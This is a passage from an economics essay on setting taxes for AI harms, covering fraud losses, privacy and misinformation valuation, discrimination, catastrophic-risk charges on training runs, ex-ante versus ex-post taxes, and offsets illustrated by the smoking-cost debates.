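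The Consumer Federation of America calls a multiplier of 7.1 conservative, because some studies imply one of 20 to 25. That would put American losses at $420 billion to $520 billion. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimates that victims in 42 countries lost $442 billion last year, according to PYMNTS's *Scamming Becomes $422 Billion Business With AI Assistance* (2026), although the headline gives $422 billion. It's hard to believe that Americans alone lost about as much as victims in all 42 countries.

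AI's share is even harder to establish. In 2025 the FBI tracked AI for the first time and recorded 22,364 complaints that mentioned it, with losses of $893 million, 4.3% of the total. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this. The figure misses victims who didn't know that AI had written the messages or faked the voice, and the FBI believes there are many. It also includes crimes that would have succeeded without AI, since swindlers who use a chatbot to write messages could often have written them themselves.

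The FBI's loss totals grew faster before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 than after. They rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by 21%, 33% and 26% in the next three years. If AI had caused a sudden wave of fraud, losses should have started rising faster after the release. Other causes, such as the pandemic and the spread of cryptocurrency, may hide AI's effect, but the totals alone are no reason to blame AI for most of the increase.

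*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides posts on Dread, a dark-web forum, into six stages of fraud. AI comes up often when people discuss tools and skills, but only 8 times in more than 1,000 events from the two stages in which they carry out the fraud and extract the money. This suggests that AI mostly helps with preparation. Forum posts are indirect evidence, though, because the organised gangs in Southeast Asia that run many of the largest investment scams may have no need to ask strangers for advice.

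A survey suggests a larger effect. In an online survey of 1,253 people by Socure, a company that sells fraud prevention, 13.4% admitted to using AI for at least one kind of fraud. Socure estimates that these people commit about six times as much fraud as those who do it without AI. Biometric Update's *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* cautions that the survey can't show that AI made anyone start committing fraud. The most active fraudsters may simply be the quickest to adopt new tools, which would make AI's effect look larger than it is.

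The table shows the damage for different assumed shares. The last column is the damage divided by 20 quadrillion tokens a year, which is how many tokens Mark Cuban's proposed token tax would need to cover to meet its revenue target.

| Share of losses that AI causes | Damage, using reported losses | Damage, using losses times 7.1 | Average per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.2 billion | $1.5 billion | 1 to 7 cents |
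| 4.3% | $0.9 billion | $6.3 billion | 4 to 32 cents |
| 10% | $2.1 billion | $14.8 billion | 10 to 74 cents |
| 25% | $5.2 billion | $37 billion | 26 cents to $1.85 |

The highest figure is almost 180 times the lowest, and the evidence is too weak to rule out much of the range. The FBI's 4.3% is a reasonable starting point only because its two errors push it in opposite directions.

These averages are still not the right tax rates, because a tax on tokens would hardly discourage fraud. The average complaint to the FBI involves a loss of $20,699. Even if a swindler used ten million tokens on one victim, a tax of 50 cents per million would cost him $5. Honest users are likely to cut back much more. Suppose the tax makes honest users use 5% fewer tokens and swindlers 0.5% fewer. By the weighted-average rule for a single rate, the best tax is then about a tenth of the average damage, or less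 than half a cent per million tokens on the FBI's figures. Requiring AI companies to screen out fraudulent requests would target the harmful use directly.

Another difficulty is that a single fraud can have several causes. About three quarters of the AI-related losses in the FBI's data also involved cryptocurrency, and many scams begin with an advertisement on social media. Suppose a $10,000 fraud needs AI, cryptocurrency and a social media advertisement to succeed. A researcher could truthfully say that each caused the whole loss. If the government charged each industry $10,000, it would collect three times the damage.

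Loss figures also leave out some harm. The FBI's ransomware figure usually excludes lost business, wages and repairs, and no loss figure includes the victim's distress. Stolen money can be counted as a loss to society because governments don't normally count the thief's gain as a benefit, though an economist might object that it is only a transfer.

### Privacy and misinformation

When an AI company uses people's private messages to train a model, or somebody uses AI to flood a website with false stories, there may be no financial losses to add up. One way to value the harm is to ask people what they would pay to avoid it. If a survey finds that people would pay an average of $20 a year to keep their messages out of training data, and the practice affects 50 million people, the estimated harm is $1 billion a year. The main source of error is that people tend to offer more in a survey, where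 they don't have to hand over the money, than they pay in practice, so these estimates are likely to be too high.

Experiments with real payments avoid this problem, but their results can depend on which option people are given first. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein gave shoppers at a mall near Pittsburgh either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that would let the researchers link purchases to the shopper's name. They then offered to swap it for the other card. About half of the shoppers given the $10 card kept it, but only about a tenth of those given the $12 card gave up the extra $2 for anonymity.

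So the share of people who valued their privacy at $2 or more was either a half or a tenth, depending on which card they started with. A tax authority would also have to choose a starting point, and these results can't show which is right. If the law treats personal data as belonging to the person, the authority would estimate how much a company would have to pay for it, and the estimate will be higher. If companies may use the data unless somebody pays them not to, the estimate will be lower.

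Experiments like this probably underestimate the privacy harm from AI. The shoppers knew what they were revealing, but someone who confides in a chatbot can't predict what a later model might reveal or to whom. The shoppers also chose only for themselves, whereas messages to a chatbot often contain other people's secrets.

Researchers can measure the harm a product does to others by asking what people would pay for everybody to stop using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students about giving up TikTok for four weeks, with real money at stake. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave while everyone else stayed, but would pay $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. Researchers who looked only at the students' individual choices would have concluded that they valued the app. Researchers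 could ask a similar question about AI-written news or fake videos. The answers would probably overstate the harm from misinformation, because people may also dislike the product for other reasons, such as the time it takes up.

A third method is to add up what people spend on checking and repair. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 photographs of damage a year, pays $3 each to check them for AI fakes and still loses $200,000 to the fakes it misses. Its total cost is $500,000. An authority should subtract the cost of any checks the insurer made before AI existed. The method usually gives too low a figure because it leaves out harm that nobody pays to fix. For example, an honest customer may wait longer for a payment, or a voter may believe a false story and never find out that it was false.

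It is hard to turn any of these estimates into a tax rate. The same paragraph can be a joke in a private message and a damaging lie in a newspaper, so a charge per token would fall mostly on harmless text. A tax on false statements alone would target the harm more closely, but an official would have to decide which statements were false.

### Where rules fit better than a tax

Of the harms listed, discrimination is the least suited to a tax. Suppose a company uses AI to screen 10,000 job applicants, and the system wrongly rejects 50 of them because of their race. A tax of $1 per application would raise $10,000, but those 50 people would still be rejected, and a competitor that screened as many applicants with a fair system would pay the same amount.

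Charging $1,000 for each wrongful rejection would solve that problem, but the authority would have to identify the 50 people, and it could then order the company to reconsider them. The tax revenue would also go to the government rather than to the people who lost the chance of a job.

The valuation methods are also unfair to the people harmed. What people would pay to avoid a harm depends on what they can afford, so a survey may produce a lower estimate of the harm from a wrongly refused loan when the applicant is poor. A tax also lets a harmful activity continue wherever it is profitable enough, whereas laws against racial discrimination prohibit discrimination even when it is profitable.

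Faivre and Cen put loss of privacy in the same group of rights-based harms. Privacy only partly fits there, because people can agree to share their data, and a price may be acceptable when they have a real choice. Without consent, a rule is more suitable. The government could require companies to test hiring or lending systems before use and compare their errors for different groups. It could also give victims a right to compensation. It would still need penalties, set high enough that no company would rather pay than comply.

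## Putting a price on catastrophic risk

Fraud estimates at least start from losses that victims reported. No AI disaster has yet killed millions of people, so an authority that wants to tax the risk of one has to work from probabilities. The marginal external damage is the extra chance of disaster from one more unit of the activity, multiplied by the loss if the disaster happens:

charge = added probability × loss

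### From a probability to a charge

Suppose a company plans a training run that would add a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone in the United States. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure Muller uses for deaths from soot, losing 340 million people would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. The charge would be a millionth of that, or $3.4 billion. If the added chance were one in a hundred million, the charge would be $34 million.

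Nobody could pay $3.4 quadrillion, which is about 110 times annual American output. But the charge only reflects what people would pay to avoid the small added risk, which is $10 for each American. The method breaks down for large risks. If a run added a 1% chance of killing everyone, the charge would be $100,000 a person, more than the country's yearly output per head.

The charge also depends on whose deaths count. If the disaster would kill everyone on Earth and the authority values each of the eight billion lives at $10 million, the charge for the one-in-a-million run is $80 billion instead of $3.4 billion. Smaller disasters add to the charge. If the same run also adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, the extra charge is $1 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $100 million.

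The authority converts the charge into a tax on compute by dividing it by the size of the run. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a charge of $3.4 billion is $34 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the company rents compute at $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the run costs $100 million and the tax is 34 times the compute bill. With an added chance of one in a hundred million, the tax is 34 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP and raises the bill by about a third. The tax equals the bill when the added chance is about 1 in 34 million. If the price of compute halved, the tax would stay the same but its ratio to the bill would double.

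The conversion treats risk as proportional to compute, which it probably isn't. Uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe is a much bigger problem, because the same run could be almost untaxed or far too expensive to carry out, depending on the estimate used.

Added risk is also hard to attribute to any one company when companies are racing. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones described each AI lab as reasoning that whatever is going to happen will happen even if it slows down. Suppose five companies are each about to train an equally dangerous model, and a 1% chance of disaster arises as soon as any one of them succeeds. If one company drops out, the other four still create the risk, so each can truthfully say that its own run adds nothing, even though the five runs together add 1%.

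A tax equal to the harm added by the fifth run would be zero, and all five runs would go ahead. The harm from the first run is 1% of $3.4 quadrillion, or $34 trillion. If none of the runs is worth that much, the best number of runs is zero, and the tax has to reflect the harm from the first. The authority therefore has to estimate the risk from all the runs the tax could prevent, not just the risk each company adds on its own.

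### Where the probability could come from

A tax authority could estimate the probability of a catastrophe from expert surveys, forecasters, risk models or insurance prices, but none of these gives the number the formula requires.

Surveys give the highest figures. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. The respondents' median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded, and the average was above 10%. Jones uses 1% as a baseline.

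These figures are for AI as a whole, so the authority has to divide the total among all the contributing runs to get the probability that one run adds. The table is based on an assumed 1,000 equal runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

| Total chance of disaster | Average added by one run | Charge per run | Charge per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | $3.4 billion | $34 |
| 1% (Jones's baseline) | 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion | $340 |
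| 5% (lower survey median) | 1 in 20,000 | $170 billion | $1,700 |
| 10% (higher survey median) | 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion | $3,400 |

The one-in-a-million example is cautious, because it implies a total risk 50 to 100 times lower than the typical researcher's answer. The averages also don't show which runs are dangerous, and most of the risk may come from a few of them.

Some leading researchers would put the total close to zero. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) contrasts Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about AI's dangers, with Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, who have dismissed such fears as overblown. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, so even leading experts disagree. Asking more AI researchers is unlikely to settle the matter, because knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone good at estimating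 the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

Professional forecasters have records that others can check, but only for events that happen fairly often. If one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million and another at one in a hundred million, the disaster will almost certainly not happen and neither will look wrong, yet the first estimate would make the charge on the company 100 times higher. Betting markets have a further problem with extinction, since nobody could collect the winnings.

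A risk model breaks the disaster into steps and estimates the probability of each. Suppose there is a 1-in-10 chance that some group tries to build a biological weapon with the new model's help, a 1-in-100 chance that the help supplies what the group was missing, and a 1-in-100 chance that the weapon then kills a million people. The combined chance is 1 in 100,000. Multiplying that by a loss of $10 trillion gives a charge of $100 million.

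Researchers can test some of the steps in this method, for example by measuring how much a model helps people with laboratory tasks. But errors in the estimates multiply. If each of the three estimates could be five times too high or too low, the charge could be anywhere from $0.8 million to $12.5 billion.

Insurance prices come from companies that lose money when they underestimate a risk. If an insurer charged a developer $3 million a year for $1 billion of cover, the chance of a full claim would probably be no more than 0.3% a year, because the premium also has to cover the insurer's expenses and profit. But the insurer would lose the same $1 billion whether a disaster did $1 billion of damage or killed everybody, so the premium doesn't reflect how far the damage might exceed that amount.

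There may soon be few insurance prices for AI risk. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2025 Financial Times report that major insurers were trying to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. That suggests insurers find the risk hard to price or fear many claims at once, but it doesn't provide a probability.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's calculation is the most developed attempt to put these probabilities to use, but it answers a different question from the one a tax authority has to answer. Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend on making it safer. If s is the share of national income that goes to reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

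s ÷ (1 − s) = effect of spending × risk × value of life

The effect of spending is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. The risk is 1%. The value of life, $10 million, is measured in years of consumption and comes to about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% and by 180 gives 0.018, so society should spend at least about 1.8% of its income on reducing the risk.

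This is a rough calculation, because the effect of spending changes as spending rises. The full model assumes that the danger arrives once, ten years from now, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending one year's national income would remove half of the removable part. If we count only people alive today, the best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

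| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of national income |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of national income. In 65% of runs it was at least 1%, which Gilson puts at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. In a third of runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

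Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of national income during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. That shows people will pay a lot to avoid dying, though Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the welfare of distant generations.

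The weakest part of the calculation is the estimated effect of safety spending. Nobody knows what a trillion dollars of safety research would achieve, and the assumption that spending a year's income would remove half of the removable risk is a placeholder. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, stressed that the numbers are hugely uncertain, but praised Jones for tackling an important problem despite the lack of data.

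The 15.8% is the model's estimate of how much to spend on safety research, not a tax rate. If safety research achieved nothing, the best budget for it would be zero, but a training run that added a one-in-a-million chance of killing every American would still do $3.4 billion of expected harm. The tax would matter more in that case, because the only way to avoid the risk would be to not do the run. Jones leaves open whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. The formula for the charge would set the rate of such a tax, so the revenue wouldn't necessarily equal the optimal spending in the model.

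Jones's model suggests a lower charge if the danger is ten years away. A 40-year-old with 40 years left to live would have only 30 by then, so Jones values each life at less than $10 million, and also discounts the future by 1% a year. Together these adjustments would reduce the value of a life to about $6.8 million, and the charge for the one-in-a-million run to $2.3 billion.

### When the worst outcomes dominate the estimate

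The example so far has used a single probability, but a regulator who isn't sure which probability is right has to average over the possibilities. The highest one can account for almost all of the average. If the regulator is 99% confident in a model that puts the added risk at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to a rival model that puts it at 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 10,000, and the charge rises from $3.4 billion to about $343 billion. Further work on the favoured model would hardly change that charge, which depends mainly on whether the rival model is given a 1% chance, a 0.1% chance or none.

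The economist Martin Weitzman made a general version of this argument about climate change in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011). The paper compares two probability curves for the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Weitzman set both curves to give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of extreme outcomes falls very fast on one curve, which has a "thin tail", and slowly on the other, which has a "fat tail".

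| Warming of at least | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 7 in 10 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 3 in 10 billion |

The curves agree on the outcomes scientists know most about but differ by a factor of 20,000 at 10°C. Past data can't show which is right, because extreme events are rare or have never happened. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that not knowing the true probabilities tends to fatten the tail, much as the 1% weight on the rival model did.

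The worst disasters dominate the expected loss when losses grow at least as fast as their probabilities shrink. Suppose a $1 trillion disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance, a $10 trillion disaster a 1-in-10,000 chance, and so on. Each disaster adds $1 billion to the expected loss, so the total keeps growing as the authority includes worse ones. If each disaster were instead 100 times less likely than the one before, they would add $1 billion, $100 million, $10 million and so on, and the total would level off at about $1.1 billion. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" describes conditions in which the total never levels off and ordinary cost-benefit analysis can't give an answer.

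The economist William Nordhaus replied that those conditions are unusual. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, points out that the theorem requires both a fat tail and people who regard the loss of all consumption as infinitely bad. Taken literally, the second condition would make society spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small its chance of hitting Earth, even one in 10²⁰. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of total disaster when preventing them is ruinously expensive.

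Nordhaus also notes that the theorem does not model policies. If nothing could prevent the very worst outcomes, they would make the expected loss enormous without changing what anyone should do. In two sets of historical data on collapses in consumption, Nordhaus finds tails that are not fat enough for the theorem to apply. He still concludes that extreme events sometimes matter a great deal.

Weitzman told critics that the basic ideas mattered more to him than the mathematical form he had chosen for them. The most useful point for a tax on AI is in his 2009 paper, which keeps the expected loss finite by putting a price on the survival of civilisation, so the result depends heavily on that price.

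An AI charge already includes a price per life. At $10 million for each of 340 million people, the loss can't exceed $3.4 quadrillion, so the expected loss is finite and Nordhaus's objection to infinite spending doesn't apply. But the ceiling and the weight given to pessimistic models are both choices, and together they can change the charge by a factor of 100, so anyone who would have to pay it has reason to dispute them.

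### Charging after the harm or before it

An authority could try to avoid estimating the probability by charging companies only for harm that happens. This ex-post tax works much like court-awarded damages. The company would then estimate the risk itself, and it may know more than the government. Guerreiro and colleagues show when this works, using a model in which a developer can sell an AI product to everyone at once or first test it on a limited group of users.

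Suppose the product is worth $50 billion, all of which the developer can collect from customers. The regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that it will do $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the developer shouldn't release the product. If the developer also thinks the chance is 1%, it expects to pay $100 billion in tax and keeps the product off the market. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that when the two sides share the same beliefs, an ex-post tax leads the developer to make the right decisions about both testing and release.

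Now suppose the developer is more optimistic and puts the chance at 0.1%. It expects to pay only $10 billion, so it releases the product. The tax is correct and the developer isn't cheating, but it underestimates the chance that it will have to pay. Optimism like this may be common, since people who fear a technology are less likely to build it.

An ex-ante tax, which the developer pays before release on the harm the regulator expects, removes most of this problem. The developer would owe $100 billion to release, so it stays out of the market whatever it believes. But the disagreement still affects the right tax in two ways.

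A disaster may also harm the developer itself. Suppose it would cost the developer $100 billion, on top of the harm to everyone else. The regulator estimates that expected loss at $1 billion, and the developer estimates it at $0.1 billion. The tax has to include the $0.9 billion difference, because the developer underestimates the danger to itself as well as to others.

An optimistic developer also tests on too many people, because it expects the test to end in permission to sell and so values the test more highly than the regulator does. In the model, the size of the test depends on the ratio of the expected gain from what it reveals to the expected harm to the people exposed to it. In one version, test size rises with the square of that ratio, so a developer whose ratio is 1.5 times the regulator's would test 2.25 times as many users. The tax on the test has to correct for this too.

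Both corrections require the regulator to know what the developer believes. If the regulator asks, the developer has a reason to claim to be equally worried, because that removes the extra $0.9 billion. If the regulator doesn't ask, it can only set one rate for developers with different beliefs. That rate will generally leave the most optimistic ones testing too widely and the more cautious ones testing too little.

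Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that it is better for the regulator to directly limit how many people may take part in the test. Every developer wants to test on at least that many people, so each tests on exactly that number, and the regulator doesn't need to learn what developers believe. After the test, the regulator approves the product or orders its withdrawal.

The EU's AI Act already provides for something like this through regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, and more than 50 financial regulators run similar schemes. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite an example of a company choosing to limit its own release. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about its risks.

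The result depends on assumptions that favour the regulator. The model assumes the regulator knows what the product is worth, so it leaves out the main advantage of a tax, which is that buyers and sellers decide for themselves which uses are worth the charge. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes on realised harm work well when developers know much more than the regulator and the two disagree little. They also report that an ex-ante tax can reach the best outcome without any approval scheme in Gans's 2025 model, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, where several lines of research have uncertain side effects.

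Testing is also a poor way to find very rare disasters. A trial with 10,000 users would probably reveal a harm that affects one user in 1,000, but would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. The trial might itself cause the disaster, and a company that lets people download its AI model can't take it back. When release is irreversible, the optimal policy in the economic model is to allow products whose expected benefit exceeds their expected harm and forbid the rest. The regulator then needs an estimate of the probability of catastrophe again, although a rough one will do if the expected benefit and harm aren't close.

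### Disasters larger than the company

Charging afterwards can also deter too little, even when everyone agrees on the risk, because no company can pay more than it has. Suppose the developer in the example agrees that there is a 1% chance of $10 trillion of harm, but has only $1 trillion. It can pay at most a tenth of the damage, so it expects to pay $10 billion instead of $100 billion, and releasing a product worth $50 billion looks profitable. If the disaster killed every American, the company's $1 trillion would cover 0.03% of the loss, and the courts might not survive to collect it. For a one-in-a-million risk of that disaster, the expected payment is $1 million against expected harm of $3.4 billion, so deducting that payment barely lowers the right tax.

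Ex-ante taxes largely avoid the problem. The model by Guerreiro and colleagues caps a developer's tax at its sales revenue. An ex-ante tax still leads to the right decision about final release, because the cap matters only when the expected harm to others exceeds the revenue, and then the product shouldn't be released. The cap does weaken the tax on testing. Once the tax has taken all the revenue from a test, adding more testers costs the developer little, although each one adds to the danger. The limit on the number of testers still works.

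Compulsory insurance would also make developers pay in advance, but only up to the policy's limit, and only if an insurer would sell one. Taxing training runs has a practical advantage over taxing the use of finished models. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, the blogger thezvi argues that a tax authority could more easily find and bill a large training run, but would be far too slow to stop an AI system that had already escaped human control. He also objects to taxing each use of a model, because that would encourage companies to build more powerful models that do more per use.

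### Slower adoption when damage is hard to undo

The charge can change over time. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that might turn out to be disastrous and that some industries couldn't abandon afterwards. In the model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it would do the least damage. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so more industries can then safely adopt the technology.

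Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology causes a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. The chance of disaster this year is about 1%. An industry would gain $1 billion a year from switching to the technology, but there is a 50% chance that it couldn't switch back, in which case a disaster would cause a loss of $300 billion. The expected loss is 1% × 50% × $300 billion = $1.5 billion a year, so the industry should wait. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 3.9%. If the other numbers haven't changed, the expected loss is $0.59 billion a year and the industry should switch.

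If firms in the industry would bear none of that loss, the right tax on using the technology starts at $1.5 billion a year and falls to $0.59 billion. At first the tax deters the industry from using the technology, but later the industry gains from using it even after paying the tax.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption, at least after an initial period. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage, so rapid improvement increases the potential damage. It also reduces the loss from waiting, because more of the technology's value lies in the future. This finding goes against the common argument that fast progress makes the loss from delay too great, but the finding holds only when the damage is large and hard to reverse.

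Because the danger differs between industries, a single tax generally can't produce the best pattern of adoption, but Acemoglu and Lensman find that separate taxes for each industry can. If the government can't set separate taxes, it can still do some good by banning the technology from the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough.

Their model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. Gans (2024) assumes instead that they learn by using it, which, according to Guerreiro and colleagues, can justify faster adoption when adoption is reversible. So the case for delay is strongest for irreversible harms that could be discovered without wide use. Ten years without a catastrophe may also be less reassuring for AI than for a technology that stays the same, since the safety record of last year's models is weak evidence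 about a much more capable one.

### A price or a limit

In 1974, Weitzman also studied whether a regulator who doesn't know firms' costs should set a price, such as a tax, or a limit on quantity. According to Guerreiro and colleagues' summary, he found that a limit is better when each additional unit costs firms about the same as the last, because a small mistake in the price then causes a large mistake in the quantity.

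Suppose five companies each value a dangerous training run at about $5 billion, and the regulator wants only one to go ahead. A tax of $4.9 billion might stop none of them, and a tax of $5.1 billion might stop all five. Issuing one permit would allow a single run without requiring the regulator to estimate the companies' valuations so precisely.

How fast the harm rises also matters. In the invented market from earlier, the best quantity was 40 units and the right tax was $20. Suppose the regulator sets either that tax or a limit of 40 units, and buyers then turn out to value every unit at $10 more than the regulator expected.

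| Harm from one more unit | Best quantity | Loss with the $20 tax | Loss with the 40-unit limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $20 | 50 | $0 | $50 |
| $20 at 40 units, rising by $4 with each further unit | 42 | $160 | $10 |

The tax lets buyers buy the right quantity when the harm per unit is constant, while the limit stops them too early. If the harm rises steeply, the same tax lets them buy far too much.

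Whether a tax or a limit suits AI better depends on where the danger comes from. If each large training run adds about the same small chance that somebody misuses a model, the expected harm per run is nearly constant and a tax works better, provided the regulator can estimate that chance. If the danger jumps once a model passes some level of ability, the harm rises steeply near that level and a limit is safer. The regulator could combine the two by charging for runs below the level and requiring permission for runs above it. It would still have to decide where the level is, and keep lowering it if it measures the level in FLOP.

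## Which benefits may be subtracted from the harm

A company that accepts the estimate of harm behind an externality tax can still ask the tax authority to subtract the good its product does. A benefit should lower the tax only if it goes to people outside the transaction and one more unit of the taxed activity causes it. Buyers' own benefits don't qualify, because buyers already consider them when deciding how much to buy.

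### Why buyers' gains don't count

In the invented market from earlier, 60 units sell at $40 each and every unit does $20 of harm. The first buyer gains almost $60 and the last gains nothing, so the average gain is $30. Buyers gain $1,800 in total and outsiders lose $1,200. A lobbyist who says that the benefits exceed the harms is right, because society is $600 better off than it would be without the market.

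The right tax is still $20. The last 20 units give their buyers an average gain of only $10 each while doing $20 of harm each, so removing them raises society's net benefit from $600 to $800. The other 40 units still sell at $60 because their buyers gain from them, so those gains need no further credit. An authority that subtracted the $30 average gain from the $20 harm would pay a subsidy of $10 per unit. Output would rise to 70 units, and society would lose $450 compared with the best outcome, more than twice the loss with no tax.

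Suppose each unit also brings outsiders $8 of benefit. The net harm is then $12 per unit, so the right tax is $12 and the market sells 48 units. But if the same total benefit came from only the first 20 units, at $24 each, the average would still be $8 and later units would bring outsiders nothing. The right tax would then be $20, and if the average benefit were subtracted, the market would sell eight units too many.

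### Money saved by smokers' early deaths

Economists have argued for decades about offsets for smoking. Viscusi (1995), in *Cigarette Taxation and the Social Consequences of Smoking*, estimated what each pack cost other Americans through insurance and public programmes. The figures below are in 1993 dollars, use a 3% annual discount rate and allow for the falling tar content of cigarettes.

| Effect on other people | Cents per pack |
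|---|---|
| Medical care | +55 |
| Taxes lost on smokers' earnings | +40 |
| Group life insurance | +14 |
| Fires | +2 |
| Sick leave | +1 |
| Nursing homes | −23 |
| Pensions | −119 |
| Net cost | −30 |

Smokers die sooner and so draw less in pensions, which left other people 30 cents better off per pack. Viscusi wrote that, at face value, estimates like these meant that smoking should be "subsidized rather than taxed".

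The result depends on the discount rate, because the pension savings come long after many of the medical bills. With no discounting, the saving is $1.63 a pack, and at 5% it becomes a cost of 32 cents. The result also depends on which harms the researcher includes. When Viscusi added deaths from passive smoking, the middle estimates were close to zero and the worst case he highlighted was a cost of 41 cents, still below the average tax of 53 cents. But that case assumes that passive smoking kills people many years after exposure, and it discounts the deaths accordingly. With no delay, his high estimate is about 90 cents. Evans, Ringel and Stech put the cost of smoking during pregnancy at 42 to 72 cents a pack, enough to cancel the 30-cent saving. Viscusi left out harm to smokers' families because he assumed that smokers already take it into account.

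The pension savings pass the test for an offset, since they go to other taxpayers and grow with each pack. The sum looks strange because it omits the smoker's own death, which Viscusi left out on the grounds that smokers know the risk and accept it. Viscusi and Hersch (2008), in *The Mortality Cost to Smokers*, later valued that loss at $222 a pack for men and $94 for women. If men ignored 1% of it when they bought cigarettes, the $2.22 a pack they overlooked would exceed the pension savings.

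People who die from power-plant soot never chose the risk, so their deaths count in full. If one of them would have drawn a pension of $20,000 a year for ten more years, taxpayers save $200,000, or 2% of the $10 million at which Muller values a death. A strict economist might subtract that 2%, but nobody could justify subtracting the pension savings while leaving the death out of the harm.

*Public Finance Balance of Smoking in the Czech Republic* (2000), which Philip Morris's Czech company commissioned from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, made a cruder mistake. It put the public budget's gain from smoking in 1999 at 5.8 billion koruna. When the study became public in 2001, CNNfn's *Morris study blasted* (2001) led with the finding that early deaths might benefit the country's finances. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the Czech public health leader Eva Kralikova replied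 that, by this logic, the government should kill everyone on the day they retire.

Early deaths saved only 1.2 billion koruna, against 15.6 billion in costs. The surplus came from counting 20.3 billion in tobacco taxes as a benefit. Without them, smoking cost the budget 14.5 billion. Tax revenue can't be subtracted from the harm when deciding how high the tax should be, because the money only moves from smokers to the treasury, and a large enough tax would make any product look harmless. The consultants warned that their figures couldn't show whether smoking was good or bad for society.

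The Institute of Economic Affairs, a think tank, revived the argument in Britain with *Smoking and the Public Purse* (2017). It estimated that smoking leaves the government £14.7 billion a year better off, including £9.5 billion in tobacco duty. The other £5.2 billion was its estimate of the net saving, because it calculated that the government avoids much more spending on pensions and care than it incurs on treatment.

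American tobacco companies also tried the argument in court, when states sued them to recover the cost of treating smokers. Moore and Mikhail, who led Mississippi's case, described how the industry claimed a credit for both tobacco taxes and early deaths. *The death credit* (MPR News, 2008) recounts that the judge in Minnesota barred the companies from arguing the point about early deaths. A lawyer for Philip Morris complained that the judge was keeping evidence from the jury "because it's horrendous".

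The academic version has lasted better. A review published by the Cato Institute describes a fairly strong consensus that smoking's measured net cost to others is about 40 cents a pack or less, but adds that researchers had paid too little attention to passive smoking.

### Smokers' lost pleasure

In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed graphic warning labels for cigarette packs. Its economists estimated the value of the health that smokers would gain by quitting, then halved it to allow for the pleasure they would lose. *Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Levy, Norton and Smith, 2016) reports that the final 2011 rule replaced this 50% deduction with a range from 10% to 93%, and that a 2014 proposal covering cigars and e-cigarettes used 67% to 84%. By 2016 the agency had stopped estimating the benefits of the cigar and e-cigarette rule and instead calculated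 how large they would have to be to cover its costs.

Health groups called the halving "wholly improper and inappropriate", and an expert hired by the tobacco industry called it arbitrary. In a comment that tobacco companies paid for, Viscusi argued that smokers know the risks and may even overestimate them.

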